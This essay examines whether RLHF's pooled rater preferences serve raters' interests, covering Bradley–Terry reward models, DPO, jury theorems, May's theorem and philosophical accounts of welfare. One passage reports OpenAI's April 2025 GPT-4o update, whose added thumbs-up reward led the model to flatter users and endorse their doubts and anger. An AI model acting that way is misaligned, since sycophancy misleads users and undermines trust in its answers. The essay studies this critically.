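# Do pooled rater preferences reflect the raters' own interests?

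## How raters' choices become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labellers, compare answers that a language model has written. They may be paid workers or ordinary users. A second model learns to predict which answers they pick, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. RLHF resembles an election because it combines many people's choices into one standard. Political theorists have long asked whether an election's result shows what is good for the people who voted, and the same question applies to RLHF and its raters.

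A pair of answers in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates a single vote. A user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The blunt answer says the user will be fine and should go through the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm answer opens with sympathy, then suggests doing one practice run, choosing one or two points the audience should remember, and resting. The practical advice is nearly the same, so a rater choosing between them is judging mostly tone. Suppose she picks the warm answer.

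That click is her *recorded choice*, and it is all that the training process receives from her. Her *preference* is how she actually ranks the two answers. The click is evidence of that ranking, but she may have clicked as she did because her instructions were to reward empathy, or because it was late and she had forty more pairs to rate. Her *interest* is whatever makes her own life go better, whether or not she prefers it. If she had a talk of her own the next morning, the blunt answer might get her to bed sooner, which would make it the better answer for her even if she liked the warm one more.

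### From a click to a score

The template for later work was InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured how sensitive candidates were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful outputs. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so four answers yielded 6 comparisons and nine yielded 36. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to guess what each customer had wanted.

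The contractors also worked under detailed written instructions. When aims conflicted, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user first in labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore make opposite choices about the same pair at the two stages without any change in her preferences.

Two contractors who saw the same comparison agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To save money, however, most comparisons went to only one person. Unlike an election, then, most pairs have a single vote, and the pooling happens inside the next component, the reward model. When several raters do see the same pair, Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that designers must decide whether to pass on only the majority's pick or the percentages on each side.

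A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the answer's score. Developers usually build it from the language model itself, by fitting a small extra layer that outputs a score in place of text. They train it with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

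Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If the warm answer scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives the warm answer a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. It then changes the model to lower the average loss. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the warm answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the blunt one, so a choice to which the model gave a lower probability changes the scores more. If 73 out of 100 raters pick the warm answer, the best-fitting difference between the two scores, for that pair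 alone, is about 1.

The same difference of 1 can come from two different groups. In one, everybody leans slightly towards the warm answer and wavers from day to day. In the other, 73 people firmly want warmth and 27 firmly want bluntness. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around a judgment that everyone shares. That assumption suits the first group, but for the second, fitting a score in effect settles a dispute, and the reward model contains an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many individual choices into one result. The resulting score is the *pooled verdict*.

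The verdict also has to cover far more cases than anyone rated. Halpern and colleagues distinguish between extending it to new answers, new prompts, and new people. Ouyang and colleagues tested a modest version of the last. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for contractors whose choices had been used in training. The drop is small, but all five groups were hired through the same process, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

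### From a score to a model

Reinforcement learning puts the score to work. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise has two parts:

average score of the answers − β × distance from the starting model

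The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β is a number the developer sets. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain why the penalty matters in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so a language model that drifts too far will produce answers whose high scores don't reflect what raters prefer. Without the penalty, the language model may also repeat only a few high-scoring answers.

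If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score. Suppose the starting model gives the warm and the blunt answer equally often, and the warm answer scores 1 higher, as before. At β = 1, the trained model gives the warm answer 73% of the time, which happens to match the split among the raters. At β = 0.2, it gives the warm answer more than 99% of the time, so the preference of 27 raters in 100 almost disappears from the model's behaviour, even though the reward model described the split correctly. Halpern and colleagues also point out that when the penalty is weak, a small difference or error in score can move a great deal of probability.

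Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They rearranged the formula for the optimum so that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Only differences between scores count in the Bradley–Terry formula, so that extra term cancels, and the language model's own probabilities can replace the scores. Training then makes each chosen answer more likely and each rejected answer less likely, relative to the starting model. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as the older method at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. DPO uses the same clicks and the same assumption about how clicks relate to scores, so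 any doubt about whether pooled choices reflect raters' interests applies equally to both methods.

### Where human comparisons stand today

In 2022 the raters' comparisons were the central signal in this kind of training, but they are now one of several. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes the later stages of training as a mixture of imitating good answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and needs no rater. Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of developers' computing power, and the newest methods centre on such checks.

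Other AI systems now also do some of the comparing. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list. More recently, developers have given an AI judge a checklist of criteria for each prompt and used its scores as rewards. Cost is a large part of the attraction. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgment less than a cent. Writing principles down doesn't settle whose views they express. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that somebody has to decide who contributes to the list and how to combine what the contributors want.

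Lambert says the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown, but reports that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments are less noisy but more biased. The claim that human data have little bias is hard to reconcile with his own account of the problems in collecting them, which include raters' weakness for long answers and flattery. Human comparisons seem to matter most where no program can check which reply is better, as with a reply to an anxious speaker. Preference tuning mainly shapes tone, manner, and other qualities that are hard to define in writing.

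Users now supply these judgments too, alongside paid raters. A paid rater typically compares two or more answers to each of many other people's requests, following a rulebook. A user who presses the thumbs-up button is rating an answer to her own request, without a rulebook and usually without a second answer to compare. She knows what she wanted, while the paid rater has to guess, and the advice will affect her. But she presses the button the evening before her presentation, before she can know whether the advice helped, so she has only her reaction to the answer to go on. Her rating of a single answer also includes no comparison, so the Bradley–Terry formula can't use it directly, and researchers have devised other training methods for such signals. However, ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer.

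OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company weighed rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval, among others, in training its models. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early assessment was that user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because the new signals together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the effect of the thumbs data alone cannot be determined from this episode.

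### Four links between the rater's good and the model's behaviour

A trained model serves the raters whose choices shaped it only if four conditions hold. Each rater's preference must reflect her interests, her recorded choice must reflect her preference, the pooled result must fairly represent all the recorded choices, and the model's behaviour must follow that result.

The link from raters' interests to their preferences lies outside the training pipeline. Neither the Bradley–Terry formula nor the training objective refers to how anyone's life goes, so a developer who perfected every later step would still depend on raters wanting what is good for them. Critics who think people often want the wrong things dispute this link. Raters' recorded choices can also differ from their preferences because of the instructions, the screen layout, fatigue and guesswork about a stranger's needs. Conitzer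 and colleagues list the relation between expressed judgments and actual preferences among the basic open questions about RLHF.

Another set of critics argues that raters' interests get lost when their choices are combined into a verdict, even if every vote is sound. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, examines this step. Halpern and colleagues report that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Those who trust pooled votes reply to both sets of critics that many imperfect judgments can still carry good information about what benefits people.

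An ordinary election has no close counterpart to the step from the raters' verdict to the model's behaviour. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model with every desirable property need not produce a language model that shares them, and the example with β = 0.2 shows one way the two can differ. Checks, checklists and written principles also shape the language model, so its final behaviour may depart from the raters' verdict for reasons no rater had a part in. It is a separate question whether the raters speak for themselves at all, or stand in for the company's designers or for the public. A failure at one step may happen to offset a failure at another, as when a tired rater clicks by mistake on an answer that she meant to reject but that would have done her more good, though nothing in the training procedure makes this likely.

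## The case for trusting the pooled vote

There are two main arguments for trusting pooled votes, and neither requires a high opinion of the average voter. The first is that if voters don't decide what is good for them, somebody else will, and that person usually knows less about their lives and has interests of his own. The second is a mathematical explanation of how a crowd can be right much more often than its members are. Political theorists developed both arguments with elections in mind, and preference training relies on both.

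### People as judges of their own interests

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that each person "is the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests", even when rulers mean well. His example was the British Parliament of his day, in which working men had no direct share. Mill thought its members sincerely wanted to help the working class and were, if anything, too generous. Yet he doubted that any leading member of either House saw merit in the workers' side on strikes. He thought the workers' view was sometimes as near the truth as the employers', and that Parliament ignored it because nobody there looked at the question as a worker would.

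Mill also argued that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than any outsider can. He thought an outsider has to rely on general rules, which may be wrong, or may be right in general but wrong for a particular person.

The political scientist Robert Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, turned the point into a rule about the burden of proof. Under what he called the presumption of personal autonomy, we should take each adult to be the best judge of her own interests unless we have a compelling reason to think otherwise. The presumption can hold even if individuals make many mistakes. To overturn it, a critic has to show both that voters judge badly and that whoever replaced them would judge better. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, ask those who call the public ignorant to show the second.

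A developer who decided alone which answers were good for users would be much like Mill's Parliament. The developer might mean well, but would also want revenue and good publicity, and would know little about any particular user's life. Raters bring in judgments from outside the company. But this argument fits some raters better than others. Mill thought a majority was usually right when its members judged how a rule would affect themselves, but as likely to be wrong as right when they judged what was good for other people in their private affairs. A user comparing two answers to her own question is judging for herself, while a paid rater comparing replies to a stranger's panic about a presentation is judging for someone else, so a defence of the paid rater's vote has to rest on how well she does that.

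Even people voting on their own behalf may not know how to serve the interests they care about. As Page and Shapiro point out, Mill himself wanted extra votes for the educated and the prosperous because he doubted that ordinary people were competent to rule. The mathematical arguments address that doubt.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right. He assumed that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct whatever anybody thinks. Each voter has the same chance, above one half, of picking the correct option. Voters are statistically independent, so learning that one of them got it right does not change the odds for the others. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is correct rises toward certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows.

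Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The same calculation for larger groups gives the figures below. The last column gives the results if each voter is right only 40% of the time.

| Number of voters | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
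|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the share of correct votes settles near 60% as votes accumulate, which is enough for a majority. The share typically strays about 15 percentage points from 60% with 11 voters, so it often falls below half, but only about 5 points with 101 voters.

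Two voters who join an odd-sized group can change its result only if one side led by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the other side. If *p* is each voter's chance of being right, the newcomers are p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong result as to overturn a right one. At 60% that ratio is 1.5, so adding them makes the group more accurate. At 40% it is two thirds, so each extra pair makes the group less accurate.

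According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, larger groups tend to be more reliable, but even very large ones are not practically infallible, because voters share evidence and influences and so make some of the same errors.

Developers apply Condorcet's picture to preference training when they treat raters as noisy instruments measuring one shared quality. On this view, the 27 raters in 100 who picked the blunt reply misjudged it. The agreement rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported for their contractors can give a rough idea of how accurate such raters would be. Suppose that every pair of replies has one right answer and that all raters err independently at the same rate. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 73% means that p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, where p is each rater's accuracy. This puts p at about 84%, and a majority of three such raters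 would be right about 93% of the time. But raters would also agree often if they all favored long answers, so the agreement rate alone cannot establish that they are competent.

Most pairs had only one vote, but errors can still cancel because the reward model learns to give similar answers similar scores. If one rater makes a mistake on a pair, other raters' choices between similar answers can outweigh it.

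Condorcet's assumption about competence is also easier for raters to meet than it may seem. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, notes that the first few pieces of information help the most in a choice between two options, so even a poorly informed person often chooses correctly. This is a large part of the appeal of collecting comparisons. Few raters could describe what makes a good reply to an anxious speaker, and fewer could write the ideal reply, but many can tell which of two replies is better.

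Page and Shapiro describe a similar division of labour in politics. If voters re-elect governments in good times and remove them in bad ones, politicians have a reason to find economic policies that work, and voters don't have to design those policies themselves. In RLHF, the language model produces candidate answers, and the raters need only recognise the better ones. The parallel is weakened because voters judge a government after living under it for years, while a rater usually judges advice before anybody has followed it.

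### The miracle of aggregation

Condorcet assumed that every voter has some skill, but surveys since the 1950s have found that many voters know very little about politics. Miller considers an electorate in which a few people are fully informed and always choose correctly, while everyone else in effect tosses a coin. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 voters are informed. The other 900 split about evenly, so the correct option gets roughly 550 votes to 450. The wrong option wins only if more than 500 of the 900 coin tosses favour it, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. The uninformed votes cancel and the informed tenth decides the result, which political scientists call the miracle of aggregation.

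Miller looked for the effect in 127 multiple-choice tests he had given to his own students over about twenty years. For each test, he invented an extra student who gave the answer most of the class had picked on every question. Real students averaged 61.7%, and the invented student averaged 86.6%. The invented student beat the class average on every test and typically ranked third. The method failed on tricky questions, where an attractive wrong answer drew a large share of the class, and it failed the same way when he reused those questions with later classes.

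He then used the 1984 and 1988 editions of the American National Election Study, a large survey of voters, to build 16 questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether Ronald Reagan or Walter Mondale was the more liberal candidate. On average, 51% of people answered correctly and 10% incorrectly, while 39% saw no difference or gave no opinion. Correct answers outnumbered incorrect ones on all 16 questions. But these are factual questions about candidates, and someone can know where two candidates stand on health insurance without knowing which plan would leave her better off.

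Page and Shapiro bring the argument closer to preferences, using American opinion polls on policy from 1935 to the late 1980s. They found 1,128 questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of them, the public's answers moved by less than 6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from sampling error. Of 173 questions asked often enough to reveal swings back and forth, only 18% showed any. Individuals' answers were much less steady. Page and Shapiro think measurement errors and passing changes of mind probably go in different directions and cancel out, leaving people's more lasting views. In their later book, *The Rational Public*, they trace collective opinion to a stable set of values that most Americans share.

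Page and Shapiro's evidence gives good reason to think that a crowd's answers carry a signal even when individual answers look like noise. It does not show that the signal tracks people's interests, since a public can be consistently mistaken. They claim no special knowledge of people's true interests and warn that the public often receives misleading information.

For RLHF, the argument implies that careless raters do limited damage. Suppose that careful raters prefer the warm reply by 73 to 27, but 30% of all clicks are random. The recorded split becomes about 66 to 34, and the best-fitting difference between the scores shrinks from 1 to about 0.67. The training signal is weaker, but the warm reply still scores higher. This holds only if the careless clicks are random, because a tired rater who always picks the longer answer adds votes to one side.

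### May's theorem

The arguments from Condorcet and from cancelling errors need a correct answer for the crowd to find. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May gave a defence of majority rule that needs none. Page and Shapiro present his result as precise support for the common belief that majority rule is the best democratic procedure. May considered rules for choosing between two options and set four conditions:

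- The rule always gives a winner or a tie.
- It treats all voters alike, so exchanging two people's ballots makes no difference.
- It treats both options alike, with no advantage for the status quo.
- If option A is winning or tied and one voter changes her mind in A's favour, A wins.

He proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Suppose the votes are equally divided and everyone switches sides. The rule treats both options alike, so the result must switch too. But the numbers on each side haven't changed, and the rule ignores who cast which vote, so the result must also stay the same. The result must therefore be a tie. If one voter then moves from B to A, the fourth condition makes A the winner, and A keeps winning as more voters join it.

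Fitting a Bradley–Terry score to a single pair of answers follows the same pattern. Every click counts equally, neither answer starts with an advantage, and the answer with more clicks gets the higher score. But May's result covers only two options. With three or more, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Page and Shapiro add a result that Rae conjectured in 1969 and Straffin proved in 1977. Majority rule gives a voter the best chance that each decision will match her preference when she faces a long series of two-way votes and doesn't know what the questions will be or how others will vote. Neither result is about interests. Someone who thinks people are the best judges of their own interests can treat a decision that matches the voter's preference as probably good for her, but a critic of her preferences need not accept that inference.

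### When voters' interests differ

Condorcet's jurors all want a correct verdict. But different outcomes may be better for different voters in an election, or different users of a chatbot, in which case no single option is correct for everyone. Miller adapts the theorem by letting the correct vote vary from person to person. He defines a voter's true interest as what she would prefer if she were fully informed, and her competence as the chance that she votes that way. He counts the result as correct if the option that serves the larger group wins.

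Suppose a fraction M of voters would be better off with option A, the rest with option B, and everyone votes for the right option with probability p. Option A's expected share of the vote is then:

pM + (1 − p)(1 − M)

If the majority makes up 60% of voters (M) and each voter votes correctly 70% of the time (p), A's expected share is 54%. Errors on both sides partly offset each other, so A's margin shrinks, but A is still very likely to win if the electorate is large. The majority can lose, however, if the minority is more competent. If the larger group votes correctly 60% of the time and the smaller group 70%, A's expected share falls to 48% and the minority's option is expected to win. Miller shows that the majority can expect to win only if its advantage in numbers outweighs the minority's advantage in competence, measured by how far each group does better than a coin toss. In this example,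 the majority is 1.5 times as large as the minority, but the minority's margin over chance is twice as big.

Miller tested this with the same election surveys. For each of 16 issues, he compared how people would have voted in a referendum on the issue with how they would have voted if they could only choose the candidate they thought was closer to their view. Barely 60% of individuals correctly identified the candidate who matched their position, yet the two results agreed on 12 of the 16 issues. On the other four, the majority position had less than 55% support, and supporters of the minority position were better informed. Miller's baseline was people's stated positions, not what they would have thought with full information. The test therefore shows that vote totals can follow preferences even when many people choose the wrong candidate, but it doesn't show how well those preferences follow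 interests.

A majority vote between two options serves most voters if they vote on their own interests, judge those interests better than chance, and do not face a minority so much better informed that its option wins despite its smaller numbers. Suppose that warm replies are better for 73 users in 100 and blunt ones for the other 27, and that each user has an 80% chance of recognising which kind is better for her. The warm reply can expect about 64% of the votes, and its victory serves the 73.

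How well the pooled vote serves all 100 on average depends on how much each group gains or loses, which a count of votes does not record. However, theoretical work from 2026 finds that RLHF does well on average utility under some conditions. The 27 in the minority may also lose repeatedly. In politics, someone outvoted on defence may be in the majority on health care, but Page and Shapiro concede that majority rule is harder to defend where the same minority keeps losing. A user who does better with blunt advice could be outvoted every time she asks for reassurance.

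## The case that preferences can be wrong about interests

The jury theorem supports pooled votes only if voters judge their own interests better than chance. Critics of preferences doubt that voters always do, but disagree about what goes wrong and what to consult instead.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a mole that has darkened over the summer and sees two answers. One is that moles often change with age and she can stop worrying. The other is that the change may be a sign of skin cancer and she should see a doctor this week. She does have skin cancer, and a doctor could still remove it. But she is frightened, so she picks the comforting answer, even though the other would have served her interests better.

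### Four accounts of an interest

Whether she chose against her interests depends on what an interest is. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, describes the main candidates. (Philosophers usually call a person's interests her "welfare".)

If welfare is the satisfaction of *actual preferences*, she is better off when the world is as she wants it to be, whether or not she feels satisfied. The comforting answer gives her something she wanted, but by keeping her away from the doctor it works against her desire to live, which is presumably much stronger. Fumagalli notes that defenders of this account can accept that satisfying an ill-informed preference sometimes frustrates a weightier one.

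If only *informed preferences* count, we have to ask what she would want if she had accurate information and had thought about it properly. But if she already knew she had cancer, she would learn nothing from the true answer and take no comfort from the false one. Many philosophers therefore ask what an informed version of her would want for her actual, uninformed self. The informed version would surely want her to see a doctor.

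If welfare is *good experience*, a calm evening counts for the comforting answer, but months of illness later count against it. If welfare consists of *objective goods* such as health, education and friendship, which benefit people whether or not they want them, the true answer is better because it protects her health.

The accounts come apart if the cancer is untreatable and she has only a few good months left:

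| Account of welfare | Better answer if doctors can treat the cancer | Better answer if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | True, if she wants to live more than she wants comfort | Comforting, unless she has plans that depend on knowing |
| Informed preferences | True | Depends on whether she would want to be told |
| Good experience | True, because it prevents later suffering | Comforting, if she can be spared the worry |
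| Objective goods | True, because it protects her health | True, if knowledge is one of the goods |

When treatment is possible, the answer she rejected is better for her on all four accounts, so a critic can call her choice a mistake without settling what welfare is. When treatment is not possible, whether she made a mistake depends heavily on which account is right. She clicks the same answer in both cases, so a reward model trained on her click would raise the comforting answer's score by the same amount.

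### Manifest and true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi believed that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her, a principle he called preference autonomy. He also believed that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. His essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) reconciles these seemingly conflicting ideas by distinguishing two kinds of preference.

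*Manifest preferences* are the ones a person's behavior reveals, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. *True preferences* are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for choosing. The woman with the mole may meet none of these conditions, since she doesn't know she has cancer, reads quickly and is afraid. When we say that she wants something bad for her, Harsanyi thinks we mean that it conflicts with her own preferences "at some deeper level". Someone who discounts her click can therefore claim to be respecting her own preferences.

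The idea of deeper preferences has some support elsewhere in economics. Lambert mentions a minority of economists who hold that people have preferences about their own preferences, a view he says RLHF does not reflect. For example, the woman might want comfort and also wish she were someone who could face bad news.

True preferences are hard to find, however. Harsanyi conceded that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences, and even more so about their true ones. Collecting more choices may not help, for a reason that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, take from earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann. A common model of choice extends the Bradley–Terry formula by adding a number, here called k, for how reliably a person picks what she values more:

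P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the values she places on the two answers. If k is 1 and she values the comforting answer 1 point more, she picks it 73% of the time. If k is −1 and she values the *true* answer 1 point more, she also picks the comforting answer 73% of the time. A negative k means she tends to choose what she values less, and no number of clicks can distinguish this case from the first. Favoring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Few people would suggest that humans generally choose what they value less, but fear could lead someone to do so when choosing between medical answers.

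Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people's errors come mostly from limited time and mental effort. Choices made after longer thought would then count for more. The assumption is reasonable, but it has to come from psychology because the clicks alone cannot establish it.

Another worry is that whoever describes the ideal chooser will build in their own values. Fumagalli quotes McQuillin and Sugden, who call complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative" concepts. Somebody must decide, for example, whether the ideal chooser dwells on survival rates or on how unpleasant the treatment will be. Rosati doubts that a real person would accept the authority of her fully informed counterpart, and Loeb thinks the two might differ so much that the counterpart's wishes would be irrelevant to the real person's good. Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice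 from his sum of society's good on openly moral grounds, even where these were people's true preferences.

Fumagalli thinks such objections defeat the ideal of a perfectly informed chooser but not a more modest standard. Preferences can be more or less informed, and the amount of information required can vary with the choice. For the woman with the mole, it may be enough to know that the mole could well be cancer and that a doctor could remove it. Most people would accept that those facts are relevant, so the modest standard works well here. It is less useful in the untreatable case, where people who know the same facts may still disagree about whether they would want to be told.

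### Preferences that shrink to fit

Better information may not help if people have stopped wanting what they cannot have. In "Sour grapes", another essay in Sen and Williams's collection, the political theorist Jon Elster starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only the fox's preferences matter, he loses nothing by going without. But he dislikes the grapes only because he cannot have them, so his dislike is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*.

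Adaptive preferences are easy to confuse with wishful thinking. In Elster's example, a man who is passed over for promotion misreads the situation if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, but changes his preference if he decides that the top job isn't worth having. The woman who believes the comforting answer about her mole is closer to wishful thinking. A user with an adaptive preference would be more like someone who has never been able to afford a doctor and has stopped wanting to know what might be wrong with her. She rates soothing answers highest, knowing they may be false.

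We can tell adaptation from learning by whether the preference reverses when the person's old situation returns. Elster discusses a farm worker who doesn't want to move to the city but comes to prefer it once he is there. Sending him back to the country will restore his old preference if he has merely adapted, but it won't do so by itself if he has learned what city life is like. We can't use preferences that adapt like this to judge which situation is better for the person. By the same test, the user's taste for soothing answers is adaptive if it would disappear once she could afford a doctor and return if she lost access again.

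In their introduction to the volume, Sen and Williams point out that a person living under a harsh regime may lack the courage or the experience to desire freedom. Freedom might still be valuable to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for the view that preferences adapt to what is available.

Elster concluded that satisfaction is sometimes worth giving up. He imagined a case in which the Industrial Revolution raised people's hopes faster than their incomes, leaving them better off materially but more frustrated. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to call that a change for the worse, but Elster disagreed because people had stopped cutting their wants to fit their circumstances. He observed that nobody wants to solve social problems with huge doses of tranquillisers. One could object similarly to a chatbot that soothes people who have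 given up on medical care, even if they sincerely rate it highly.

But it can be sensible to accept limits. Elster allowed that people may deliberately train themselves to want what they can get, as the Stoics advised, and may be happier for it without being any less free. He admitted he had no general criterion for telling which wants are a person's own, but he offered partial tests. If someone wants to do a thing and knows she is free not to do it, a lack of alternatives did not produce the want. Losing one option also should not reverse a person's ranking of the others. A fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries has no reason to switch after giving up on grapes.

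Often, though, only the history of a preference can show whether it is adaptive, and a rating doesn't record that history. An outsider who discounts a contented person's choices without knowing it may be condescending. The argument therefore gives a reason to distrust some ratings but little help in identifying them.

### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that people's preferences can be good evidence of what will make them better off, but that satisfying a preference does not in itself make them better off. He considers this evidence reliable when people are trying to benefit themselves, have accurate beliefs, and are good judges of what is good for them. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) stress that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to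 prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2012) concludes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare.

This approach avoids much of the dispute about what welfare is, because a preference could be evidence of pleasant experiences or of health. It also lets us trust a person on some subjects and not others. Paid raters fail the first condition, because they judge answers to other people's questions. Users rating answers to their own questions usually meet it, but they often ask chatbots about things they don't know. The woman with the mole can judge whether an explanation is clear and whether its tone upsets her, but not whether the diagnosis is right. A single approval score mixes her reliable judgments of clarity and tone with her unreliable judgment of the diagnosis.

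We can't check whether preferences are reliable evidence of welfare without some other way of telling what benefits people, and if we had that, we might not need the preferences. Hausman's view can survive this difficulty if rough knowledge is enough. Almost everyone agrees that dying of a treatable cancer is bad for a person, so we can test a person's judgment on such cases and then decide how far to trust it on other cases. But where preferences fail the test, critics still have to meet Dahl's demand to show that someone else would judge better.

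### Welfare economics with inconsistent choices

Economists have traditionally inferred what is good for people from what they choose, but people often choose differently when the same options appear in a different order or at a different time. One response is to look for the true preference behind the conflicting choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) think this search leads to endless controversy, so they define welfare directly in terms of choice and rely only on the choices that don't conflict.

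Their method separates the options from what they call *ancillary conditions*. These are features of the situation, such as the time of the decision or which option is the default, that may affect what a person chooses but should not affect anyone's assessment of the result. An option x is better for a person than y if, under all the conditions considered, she never chooses y when x is available.

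Suppose the woman with the mole can have the comforting answer, the true one, or a vague one. At night she ranks them comforting, true, vague. In the morning she ranks them true, comforting, vague. She never picks the vague answer over either of the others, so both are better for her than the vague one. Her choices between the comforting and true answers conflict, so the method does not rank those two. By contrast, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same choices gives each answer a score. If she picked the comforting answer over the true one in 6 of 10 comparisons, its score would be about 0.4 higher, and the conflict between her night and morning choices would look like noise.

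Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation has no cycles, so every finite set has at least one option that no other beats. They also show that no criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. But because the method never overrules a consistent choice, it cannot detect a mistake that someone makes every time. If fear leads the woman to pick the comforting answer at every hour of the day, the method ranks that answer as better for her.

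To deal with such cases, Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to drop some choices from the data, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. Deciding which choices to drop brings back the earlier dispute. One person may trust the morning choice because the woman is calm, and another may trust the night choice because that is the only time she feels how much comfort is worth to her. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict between choices made in advance and choices made in the moment, and accept that the pattern of choices cannot settle it.

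### Aligning systems with a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject the assumption that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons. A person judges the options by separate standards, weighs those judgments against each other if she can, and then chooses. The true answer about the mole is more honest, but the comforting answer may seem kinder. The woman's click records which answer she picked but not how she weighed honesty against kindness, so it is a poor guide to what she would want in a different situation.

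Sometimes a person weighs two options and still cannot compare them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a richer one without political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better or that they are equally good. A reward model can give two options the same score, but it cannot record that a person is unable to compare them.

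They also argue that most raters' choices are judgments about the answers rather than preferences about the raters' own lives. Developers ask which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, much as one might ask which of two knives is sharper. The results may not match what people want for themselves or what they think is right overall. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Counting those answers equally may measure users' immediate enjoyment fairly well, but it leaves out the legal and moral claims of the copyright holders.

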